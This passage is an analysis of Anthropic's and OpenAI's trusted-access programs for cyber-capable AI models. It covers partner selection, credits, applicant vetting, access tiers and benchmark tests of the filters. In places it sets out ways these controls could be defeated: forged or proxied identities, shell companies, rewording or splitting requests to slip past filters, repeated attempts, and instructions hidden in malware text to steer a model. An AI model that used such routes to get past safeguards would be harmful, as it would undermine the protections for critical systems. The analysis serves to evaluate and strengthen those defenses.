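A small group suited a model for which Anthropic had no adequate safeguards, because the company could work closely with each partner. The partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. But a small group leaves out organizations that many others depend on. According to a secondhand account from Liverton Security, a security vendor, curl's maintainer, Stenberg, criticized the first cohort for leaving out many of the projects the internet depends on.

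On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries. They included organizations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors that had few places in the original group. Many were vendors or nonprofits whose code other organizations rely on. Anthropic said that for most of these partners, an attack could put more than 100 million people at risk. A regional water utility serves far fewer people than that, so many of the water-sector partners are probably suppliers. Anthropic didn't name any of the new organizations in its announcement, so outsiders couldn't check.

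Anthropic said it would next give priority to more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. By October, it was relying much less on invitations. It announced that month that Glasswing's members would join the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which is open to applications.

### OpenAI's stated criteria

OpenAI took a different position a week after Glasswing opened. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and to hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It would admit them by "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and would automate more of the process over time. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher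 at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

At first, though, passing an identity check gave access only to the lower tiers. OpenAI initially gave GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less, to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days later, names 17 organizations that had joined the wider program. Eight are banks or investment companies, and none is a utility, a hospital or a local government. Five of the 17 were also among Glasswing's eleven. OpenAI described the 17 as "already world-renowned for enterprise security leadership". Large, well-protected American companies were therefore prominent in both programs, even though the two chose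 partners differently.

Criteria such as a verified identity determine who is eligible for access, but not who should get it first. Places then go to whoever hears about the program and has time to apply, usually an organization with a security team. A developer that sends invitations can put a water supplier ahead of a bank, but it can invite only organizations it has thought of, and it is most likely to think of its customers and business partners.

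By September, OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, about ten times Glasswing's total in June. This comparison overstates the difference, because one organization may have several workspaces and OpenAI's figure includes users of Daybreak Blue, which offers mainstream models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red, which offers specialized cyber models, is more like Glasswing, but OpenAI's total doesn't separate Red users from Blue users.

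A week after publishing that figure, OpenAI adopted an even simpler criterion for part of its program. It said it would approve every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue at half price, while those that wanted Daybreak Red would have to request it and pay full price. Such a rule is quick to apply and hard to make exceptions to, but it treats a federal agency with its own security center the same as a town hall with a part-time technician.

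Stated criteria work best for capabilities that many people can safely have, because such criteria admit defenders whom no developer would have thought to invite. When a model is so dangerous that only a few partners can have access, someone has to rank the candidates, and the developer should publish its reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved toward combining stated criteria with choosing partners individually. OpenAI gave GPT‑6 Cyber to select customers first while keeping its broader tiers open, and Anthropic now takes applications at three levels.

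### The organizations left waiting

Ee and Kraprayoon accept that keystone defenders should go first, since IAPS's own framework recommends it. But in June 2026 they complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These organizations often run old systems, have underinvested in security for years, and compete for staff with banks that pay more. Many survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had little reason to target them. If AI makes attacks easy, that protection will disappear, and the organizations that get access last will lose the most.

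A hospital that can afford a model still has to fit it into systems the hospital can't switch off and have someone supervise what the model does. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that such organizations have long lacked the budget, people and time to improve their defenses. OpenAI conceded in September that access helps frontline defenders only if they also have training and support.

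Even a free service makes work for the people who receive it. In the fall of 2026, curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Anthropic scans important open-source projects on its own machines and sends the results to the maintainers, so a project can benefit from a model without operating one. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first message, on November 5, reported 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs.

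Curl's team confirmed only five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of them minor. It classed 36 as bugs with no importance for security and rejected the other four. One of those four included a proposed change that would have introduced the flaw it described. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote, and he said it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Curl has an experienced team that has already handled many AI-generated reports, and a project with a single volunteer would probably cope less well.

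A developer can do more of this checking before it contacts anyone. For an earlier scan of open-source code, Anthropic relied mostly on six independent security firms to assess 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated as severe, and 62.4% of those ratings were confirmed. Programs that want to help small projects should budget for such reviewers, and should count a project as served only when its maintainers can handle the findings they receive.

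Giving selected defenders early notice predates powerful AI. In January 2018, researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of computer processors that could let a program read secrets it should not have had access to. Chip makers had known about the flaws since mid-2017, and a small group of companies had been preparing fixes under an embargo, an agreement to keep silent until a set date. Secrecy made sense because nobody could quickly replace the world's processors. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that such hardware can stay in service for decades, so it is much easier to give defenders a head start on workarounds than to retrofit fixes once attacks begin.

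When a flaw is under embargo, a company that runs servers but isn't told in advance can start work only when attackers can. A trusted access program can leave outsiders further behind, because an embargo covers only particular flaws, while partners can keep using the model to find new ones. The partners should therefore include organizations that have to test and install a fix across many machines, as well as those that write it.

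### Reaching many through a few suppliers

Developers can answer part of the criticism by choosing partners who protect other organizations. Software makers do this through updates, and security suppliers by working directly for their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a program for consultancies such as Accenture and security companies such as CrowdStrike, which use OpenAI's models on their customers' behalf. For a utility with two IT staff, relying on such a company is much more realistic than running a model itself. The developer also doesn't have to assess thousands of small organizations.

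Giving early access to security vendors helps only the organizations they supply. By IAPS's count, CrowdStrike works for about 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, and most of those could manage without special help. Ee and Kraprayoon think vendors have little incentive to build products for small critical organizations, which form a small and fragmented market. A developer that wants to protect water systems should therefore choose some suppliers that specialize in industrial equipment, even if they have few customers.

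A program can also reach many people through large operators. In September, OpenAI held its second meeting for utility companies, with participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia who together serve more than half of the US population. A program could cover that half by working with relatively few organizations. The rest of the population depends on utilities that didn't attend, many of which are likely small.

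Relying on suppliers also concentrates risk. Security products often sit at the edge of a network and have broad access to what is inside it. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in networking devices of this kind. In an earlier attack, intruders hid malicious code in a routine update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and the update reached some 18,000 organizations. Because a flaw in such suppliers' products would expose so many other organizations, developers have good reason to admit these suppliers early and should hold them to stricter security conditions than ordinary customers.

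### What usage credits can buy

Developers have also offered usage credits, which let an organization run a model without paying. If Anthropic had divided its $100 million in credits equally among the roughly 50 initial Glasswing partners, each would have received about $2 million. The credits matter more to open-source groups and other organizations without large budgets than to Apple and Microsoft, which could have paid for their own use even at the later price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

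Anthropic also donated $4 million, which is much less than the value of its credits but, unlike them, can be used to pay people. It gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security initiatives, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects.

In April, OpenAI offered $10 million in credits, its first offer after Glasswing. The initial recipients were Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, specialist security companies that look for flaws in software other people use. These companies are what IAPS calls force multipliers. Credits suit them well because they already know how to confirm a flaw and explain it to the maintainer.

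The $1 billion that OpenAI promised in September is meant for organizations with less money and fewer staff. OpenAI is giving priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It had made a similar but smaller offer after attacks on American water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. The company says teams used this support to check their code and settings and confirm repairs while the water systems kept running. Outsiders haven't evaluated the effort, but offering help along with credits at least addresses the shortage of staff.

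OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how much of the $1 billion will pay for such help. It puts training, technical support and partnerships under the same figure as subsidized access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the sum as credit for OpenAI's own products. If most of it is credit, the utility won't have to pay for the model but will still have to find someone who can use it.

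OpenAI also wants recipients to use the money within six months. That deadline makes sense if defenders have only a short head start, but it favors applicants who can begin at once. A power company may need time to document a change to regulated equipment, and a town may have a slow purchasing process. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access, so a small organization might spend scarce staff time on an application and get nothing.

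The same announcement describes a smaller project that responds more directly to Ee and Kraprayoon's criticism. OpenAI is working with MS-ISAC, an organization that provides threat information and emergency support to thousands of American public bodies. A first group of public-sector and water-system defenders will get access, guided training and hands-on help. If the pilot works, MS-ISAC could offer the same support to more of its members, including many that no AI developer would have selected individually.

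Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to go further and fund engineers to work inside organizations that can't afford their own. They also want government laboratories to build digital copies of control systems, so operators can test tools without endangering a real plant. Their example is ARPA-H, a US health research agency, which is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals. One of its teams is building digital copies of whole hospitals for testing. This work takes longer than handing out credits, so a developer that wants low-maturity organizations to benefit from a head start has to begin preparing them before the model is ready.

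Developers should also be careful about what they count as success. The number of credits used is easy to report, but it would rise fastest if large suppliers took most of the money. For the water program imagined earlier, a better measure would be how many utilities closed their exposed remote logins by the deadline.

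## Checking who the applicants are

When outsiders apply to a program, its reviewers have to check who they are, whether their work is defensive and authorized, and whether they are good at it. An applicant can pass one check and fail another. For example, a criminal can hold a genuine passport, an honest technician may be unable to tell a real flaw from a false report, and someone who passes an exam in breaking into networks may also break into them without permission.

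In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI verified applicants' identities but relied heavily on what applicants said about their purpose. Anthropic publicly listed the proof of competence it wanted for its middle tier, while OpenAI described its requirements only in general terms.

### What the evidence can establish

An individual proves their identity with a passport, driver's license or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the document must be the physical original, not a photocopy, scan or license stored on a phone. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying on its behalf also shows ID. An outside company, Persona, runs the check and keeps the images.

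A successful check shows only that the applicant had a convincing document and a matching face. An attacker could try a forged card or a faked selfie, but it might be easier to pay someone with a clean record to pass the check and hand over the account. A state's hackers could get genuine passports in invented names from their own government. How often any of this happens in these programs is unknown. Honest applicants sometimes fail the check, and Anthropic lists blurry photos, expired cards and mistyped registration numbers among the causes.

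Checking identity is still worthwhile because a developer can ban applicants it has identified and report them to the police. This should deter criminals who live where the police would act, but it will deter a state's hackers much less.

An applicant's purpose is harder to check. Applicants describe their work and promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test, but an impostor can do the same. A history of privately reporting flaws to software makers is better evidence, as is a contract with a client. But permission applies only to a particular job. A tester hired to attack one hospital's network has no right to attack another's. Reviewers who approve the tester in advance can't know which networks the tester will later attack, so catching unauthorized attacks requires monitoring after approval.

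Competence is the easiest trait to document. Testers can take exams in penetration testing, speak at conferences, or earn credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Competent users waste less of the head start and are less likely to break something during a test. But good attackers are competent too, so strong evidence of skill should never make up for weak evidence of purpose.

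A CVE credit is more useful than an exam result because it suggests that the applicant found a flaw and reported it. But it is probably becoming less useful, because an attacker could use a public model to find a minor flaw, report it to earn the credit, and keep serious flaws secret.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a web form, *Cyber Use Case*, for people who believed the company's filters were blocking legitimate work. The current version has three tiers, and Anthropic asks for more evidence for the tiers that remove more safeguards.

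| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Evidence | Photo ID; registration details for organizations | The same, plus proof of security testing work | Proof of permission to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier doesn't allow |
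| Taken on the applicant's word | Description of the work; basic account security | Also staff background checks and control of devices; for in-house teams, permission for each test | Also further device security |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

While an organization waits for a decision on a higher tier, it gets access to a lower one if it qualifies for it. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government, and those take the longest.

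Anthropic asks for different proof from different applicants for Red Team Access. A company with its own red team must first show that it takes security seriously. It can submit an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both from outside auditors. It can also use the cybersecurity section of its annual report or a bug bounty program that has paid for reports for at least a year. The company then names the team and its leader, gives the team's approximate size, and supplies testers' qualifications, public examples of their work, or a redacted report of an internal test.

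These documents are less informative than they look. An auditor who certifies how a company protects its data hasn't assessed whether its red team is skilled or honest. A redacted report shows how the team writes up a test, but the redactions may remove the details a reviewer needs to confirm that the test took place. Anthropic reduces the risk of forgery by preferring links to public registries and certificate issuers that it can check itself. It also wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant's, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

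A specialist testing firm needs only one proof in its own name. This can be a recent credit in the CVE list of known vulnerabilities, authority to assign CVE numbers, accreditation from a body such as CREST, or full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams). These proofs differ greatly in strength, since a CVE credit may reflect a single afternoon's work, whereas accreditation generally means an outside body has assessed the firm.

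Anthropic has a separate route for smaller firms that have none of these. They must have been in business for at least a year, describe their services publicly and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. They must also supply a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. A criminal group could meet these conditions by buying an old company and getting an accomplice to act as the client, but that takes more planning than filling in a form. Oddly, these conditions seem harder to fake than a single CVE credit, which is enough for other firms. Anthropic says that matching one of its descriptions doesn't guarantee approval, so reviewers can still turn down a firm whose only evidence is credit for one trivial vulnerability.

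Glasswing's members move to the top tier without new approval for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic chose most of them for their reach, but the tier's rules require a need to attack critical systems. Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure doesn't qualify them by itself. A former Glasswing member may therefore have more access than a new applicant would get for the same work.

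### What a wrong approval gives away

Lighter checks make sense where an impostor would gain little. Anthropic tested what its safeguards allow at different tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage hacking challenges five times each. Without program access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded, as Help Net Security reports. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34.

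ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model scores 68% on this test with Red Team access, practically the same as the 67.6% it scores with no safeguards. An impostor who reaches the Red Team tier therefore gets nearly everything the model can do, at least on this test, so Anthropic has good reason to spend two weeks on those applications and only two days on the others.

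The Defense Access result of 4 out of 50 is less reassuring than it looks. The challenges required whole operations, but an attacker may only need help confirming that a flaw is real, which the tier allows. Anthropic also ran the test itself, and it used Opus 5.5 even though the tier includes the Mythos models, which are Anthropic's strongest for cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's separate routes

OpenAI built its program around an automated identity check. By April 2026, individuals could verify themselves on a web page, and companies went through an OpenAI representative (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In August, OpenAI split the program into Daybreak Blue and the more restricted Daybreak Red (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*).

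Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key before they can start the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the check covers a government ID and uses know-your-customer methods, which banks developed to confirm their clients' identities. None of these steps tests whether the person can do security work, and an attacker can also use a security key to protect an account.

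According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona first verifies a company, and OpenAI then checks whether it is eligible and suitable. An organization needs separate approval for Red, and another for GPT‑6 Cyber within Red. Because Anthropic also uses Persona, a fake company that gets past Persona once may have a good chance of doing so again.

OpenAI says reviewers may ask about an applicant's security capabilities and planned work, and that they consider the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. An identity check fits the objective criteria the company promised in April, but reviewers have to use judgment to assess an applicant's likely contribution to cybersecurity. OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak give no target times for decisions and no list of certificates like Anthropic's.

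Publishing a detailed list of accepted evidence shows impostors what to forge, but it helps honest applicants more, especially small firms that can't call an account manager to ask what is missing. An organized attacker can learn an unpublished standard anyway by sending in several applications. Developers can publish the kinds of evidence they accept without revealing how they detect forgeries.

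### Three applicants

The effect of these rules depends on who is applying. The three applicants below are invented, but the rules are those of early December 2026.

A **bug-bounty hunter** who works alone and has reported a dozen flaws to software makers applies for Anthropic's Defense Access. She shows her passport, takes a selfie if asked, describes her work and confirms that her account is secure. She should hear back in two days. Help Net Security reported in October that individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities might qualify, but Anthropic doesn't list such a record among the required documents. Her public profile on a bug-bounty site could still speed up the review. Anthropic verifies her identity but relies mostly on her own description to judge her purpose.

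She can then use the model to confirm flaws, but not to write the demonstration exploits that her reports may need, because exploit development is reserved for the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. She might get around this rule by registering a company and reporting her next flaw in its name, since Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit as one form of proof from testing firms. Registering a company would not make her more trustworthy, and an attacker could do the same.

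She can get Daybreak Blue from OpenAI if the program is available in her region, she buys a security key, and she passes the identity check. A 17-year-old with the same record would be too young. Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT‑6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, so she would get fewer refusals only on some older models.

A two-year-old testing firm has six employees, two of them with offensive security certificates, but no CVE credit or accreditation. It can apply through Anthropic's route for smaller firms, using last spring's report for a dental chain as evidence of recent work. Anthropic can verify the company's registration and look up its testers' certificates, but has to take the firm's word that it has checked its employees' backgrounds.

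Approval doesn't yet let the firm use the model for client work, which is most of its business. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a company sells, and aims to complete each review in about a week. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients may receive only the finished work. If the firm waits for Red Team Access before applying to serve clients, the two reviews will take three weeks at the target speeds. That is about a sixth of a four-month head start, the low end of AISI's estimate. Reviews are currently running late.

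OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval covers only a company's internal work, not security services sold to others, so a firm that sells those services would have to apply to OpenAI's separate partner program for security companies. These extra approvals give developers more control over who benefits from the models. They also place the most burden on the small firms that a water utility or a dental chain might be able to afford.

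**A bank's in-house red team** has 30 testers and attacks only the bank's own systems. The bank's identity is easy to establish because it has a registration number, a regulator and an annual report. The bank sends Anthropic the report's cybersecurity section, the name and size of the team, and some of the testers' certificates. If it applies as an operator of critical infrastructure, it must also be listed in its sector's registry. The bank confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and Anthropic accepts this without checking.

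The checks are weakest for individual testers. An administrator at the bank can add people to the approved team without a new application, up to the tier's limit of 75. The bank must ensure that they all meet Anthropic's security requirements, but Anthropic's published process doesn't include a passport check for each tester. A dishonest employee could therefore get in through the bank's approval. Anthropic may know less about that employee than about the bug-bounty hunter, whose face and passport were checked, even though it knows much more about the organization involved.

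If the team wanted to attack the system banks use to send each other money, it could apply for Specialized Access. It would have to prove that it had permission to test that system and explain what Red Team Access prevented it from doing. Anthropic gives no date for a decision, so the team couldn't plan around one. At OpenAI, the bank could need three approvals, for Blue, Red and GPT‑6 Cyber.

### Turning away defenders to stop attackers

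Reviewers can mistakenly admit an attacker or reject a defender. Suppose 10,000 people and organizations apply and 50 are malicious. A moderate check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. A stricter check catches 98% but wrongly rejects 20%. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Moderate check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers admitted | 5 | 1 |
| Defenders turned away | About 500 | About 2,000 |

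Even with the moderate check, about 11 of every 12 rejected applicants are honest, because honest applicants are much more common. A rejection is therefore poor grounds for suspecting an applicant.

The stricter check keeps out four more attackers and turns away about 1,500 more defenders, or roughly 370 for each attacker. It is worth using if one attacker with access would do more harm than those 370 defenders would prevent. That seems doubtful for Defense Access, given how little the model achieved on Anthropic's test. It is much more plausible for Red Team Access, where an attacker would have almost all of the model's abilities.

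A developer can also reduce the harm of wrongly rejecting an applicant. Anthropic lets rejected applicants keep using its public models and any lower tier they qualify for. It also offers a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access because the customer can't steer the model toward an attack. A company that fails the check can still benefit from such a scan, which makes a strict check on direct access easier to justify.

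Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which also changes these numbers. If the reviews were independent, one retry would cut the number of defenders the moderate check rejects from about 500 to 25 and raise the number of attackers it admits from 5 to about 10. After five attempts, which could take little more than five weeks in the Defense tier, it would admit about 20 of the 50 attackers. Real reviews aren't independent, since reviewers can compare a new application with the old one. Still, most of the benefit to defenders comes from the first retry, so it would be sensible to examine a third or fourth application much more closely.

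Such mistakes have already affected users. OpenAI acknowledged that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and it asked those users to apply again. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user reports failing the new check after having been approved for more than a month. Unless the requirements or the user's circumstances had changed, one of the two results must have been wrong. OpenAI's support staff can't explain such results, so the user had no way to tell which. OpenAI hasn't said on its help page how many accounts the error affected.

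The published figures aren't yet enough to judge how well either company's checks work. OpenAI's September count of approved organizations helps little without the number that applied. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has refused or how many impostors it has found.

A refusal rate alone wouldn't show how well the checks work, because a high rate could mean that many attackers applied or that many legitimate defenders were wrongly rejected. A developer could estimate how often it makes this mistake by giving a random sample of rejected applications to a second group of reviewers who don't know the first decision. It could also publish how many approved accounts in each tier it later removed for abuse. That number would exclude undetected impostors, but it would put a lower limit on how many got through.

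## Handing over the technology

After approving a partner, a developer must decide how much access to give. It can run the model itself and send the partner a list of the flaws it finds, or it can give the partner a copy of the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Most arrangements fall in between, with the partner or a security firm using a model that stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The more access the developer gives, the more the partner can do without asking, and the harder it is for the developer to notice or stop misuse.

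| What the partner gets | Best suited to | Cost in speed and reach | Programs that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | Software makers and volunteers without security researchers | The developer's budget or product limits what gets searched | Claude Security, Anthropic's OSS Scanner |
| Work by a security firm that has access | Utilities, hospitals and others with few IT staff | Extra approvals, and only the firm's customers benefit | Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, Cyber Verification Program |
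| A hosted model with reduced safeguards | Organizations with their own security team | Vetting, and some wrongly blocked work | Project Glasswing, Cyber Verification Program, Daybreak Blue |
| A hosted model trained for security work | Red teams and vulnerability researchers | Stricter vetting and fewer users, plus time to train the model | Daybreak Red, Fairwind Program |
| The weights | Operators of isolated networks | Expensive hardware, and the developer can't take the model back | None known |

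### Findings without the model

Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, gives customers findings without letting them steer the model. It now runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The customer picks a code repository, and the model reads the code and returns a list of flaws. Each entry has a category from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit for any of the flaws. For help with repairs, the customer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with whichever models the organization already has. A person must approve every patch.

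This suits a company that writes software but employs no security researchers. It is quick to start because an administrator on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can switch it on, and the company pays ordinary usage rates. But the scanner reads only code, so it won't find a water utility's exposed remote login. The customer also gets no demonstration exploits, so somebody has to check which reported flaws are real, as curl's maintainers had to do with OSS Scanner's results.

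A list of flaws can still help an attacker if the code belongs to someone else. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to judge from the code, because most companies' software includes open-source parts that many others use. An attacker could copy a popular program into a repository, scan it and learn where the flaws are, but would have to write the exploits some other way. Fort's experiments suggested that this is the part weaker models struggle with.

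That risk mostly disappears if the developer also chooses what to scan and sends the results straight to the maintainers, but then the developer usually pays. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel at $1.2 million. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that the company was using a significant amount of its computing power on open-source code for free. Such searches can protect millions of people who never apply to a program, but only if they use software the developer chose to search.

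### Working through security firms

A security firm that operates the model for a utility can examine the utility's network as well as its code, and can stay to help with repairs. In August, OpenAI named 16 members of its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, including the consultancies PwC and KPMG, the testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps, and the security product makers Fortinet and Cloudflare. They can use Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red, depending on the job.

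The customer doesn't get access to the model. The security firm agrees with the customer on what it may test, and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. OpenAI says the safeguards "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. It doesn't specify which of these every job must have.

Anthropic has more detailed rules for approved firms that want to serve customers. They distinguish three kinds of offering:

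- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude on the customer's code or systems and hand over only finished work, such as a report or patched code.
- With a constrained product, customers use software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. A tool that scans a company's code and displays suggested patches could qualify.
- An unconstrained product lets customers give the model their own instructions, for example in a chat window. Anthropic isn't accepting applications for these yet.

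A company officer has to sign off on each application, and Anthropic can expel a firm that serves customers without approval. Anthropic also tries to consider who the work is ultimately for. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that someone will pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.

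In a managed service, a person at the firm checks every result before the customer sees it. This catches some errors and some misuse, but it limits the firm to as many customers as its staff can handle. A product can serve thousands of customers at once. In August, Anthropic said the fastest way to reach hospitals and utilities was to build Mythos into the tools defenders already use. In October it still wasn't reviewing applications for products under the new program. It has since opened applications for constrained products, but only with the abilities of its Defense tier. A firm with the right approvals could therefore have its testers use Claude to attack a client's network, but it couldn't sell software that does the same automatically. OpenAI already lets approved partners build its cyber models into products.

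Anthropic has good reason to be slower with products, because a model can still be steered when its prompt is hidden from customers. A tool that analyzes malware has to read text written by attackers, who can hide instructions to the model in it. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its task. Outsiders would need test results to judge how well those measures work.

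### How a tier works

Partners with their own security teams usually want to use the model directly. Developers can make this safer without building a separate model for each group. According to Anthropic, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An access tier in Anthropic's program is therefore largely a setting for the classifiers that filter requests. A company's administrator can give one small group Red Team permissions and the rest of the security team Defense Access, and leave everyone else on the public settings.

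To apply such settings, the filters have to distinguish types of work. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the government's suspension, it published the four categories its classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | How Fable 5's filters treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
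| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, taking malware apart | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

The filters can't sort every request correctly, so Anthropic also blocks requests that come close to the dangerous categories. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more honest work. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

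The three tiers open up the high-risk category in steps. The first lets defenders confirm that a flaw is real, the second lets them write exploits and imitate the methods of particular attackers, and the third lets them carry out authorized attacks on critical systems.

Defense Access also unlocks some work that Anthropic never meant to block. Anthropic classed taking malware apart as benign, but it warns users outside the program that its filters may interrupt malware analysis. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake, and Anthropic says it is refining the filters to make this less common.

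Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including destroying data or devices on a large scale, overwhelming a service with traffic so that nobody can use it, causing physical damage, extortion, and election interference. Anthropic also forbids any request from a user who states a malicious purpose. Real-time filters still stop Red Team users from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't loosen the filters for biology or other fields.

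Specialized Access has the fewest blocks, and ETV Bharat treats it as equivalent to having no safeguards in Anthropic's main test of the tiers. At that level, bans on certain uses probably depend more on contracts and monitoring than on filters.

A hosted model can reach many organizations quickly once they are approved. Partners who want Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. Lower prices also help smaller teams. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

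### Anthropic's test of its tiers

Anthropic tested its tiers on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular. Irregular argues in *CyScenarioBench* that older tests set isolated tasks, which the best models increasingly solve, and so miss the uncertainty of real attacks and the way each step depends on earlier ones. It is particularly concerned about whether models let people with little skill carry out such attacks.

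Anthropic published the results on October 6, 2026, in its announcement *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of 10 challenges five times at each access level. Without program access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%), close to its 67.6% success rate with no safeguards.

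The most reliable result is the difference between Defense Access, with four successes in 50 attempts, and Red Team Access, with 34 in 50. Chance alone could hardly explain a gap that large. The filters can therefore let people do defensive work while stopping most complete attacks, at least when nobody disguises the requests.

The exact rates are much less certain. If all 50 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 19% for the Defense tier and about 54% to 79% for the Red Team tier. The real uncertainty is larger, because five attempts at the same challenge tend to succeed or fail together. The four Defense successes could all have come from one challenge that the filters failed to recognize, or from four different ones. The 67.6% figure must also come from a different number of attempts or a different way of scoring, because 67.6% of 50 is 33.8. Its near-match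 with 68% is partly luck, though the absence of any blocks at the Red Team tier supports the same conclusion.

Every Defense attempt that got past the filters succeeded. An impostor might therefore keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, nine attempts would give the impostor a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, Anthropic could notice the blocked attempts and close the account. But a patient attacker would reword requests or split the job into steps that look harmless on their own, and an attempt that the filters stopped halfway may already have produced something useful.

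At the Red Team tier, the filters didn't slow these attacks. The ten challenges evidently didn't trigger the blocks that remain at that tier, such as those on ransomware, so the test can't show how well those blocks work. For uses that aren't blocked, Anthropic relies on having approved the right people and on noticing when they misuse the model.

The test also doesn't measure how often the filters interrupt honest defenders. A tier that blocked every request would have scored even better at stopping attacks. To evaluate Defense Access properly, Anthropic would need to publish a second number, such as the share of ordinary incident investigations that users can finish without being blocked.

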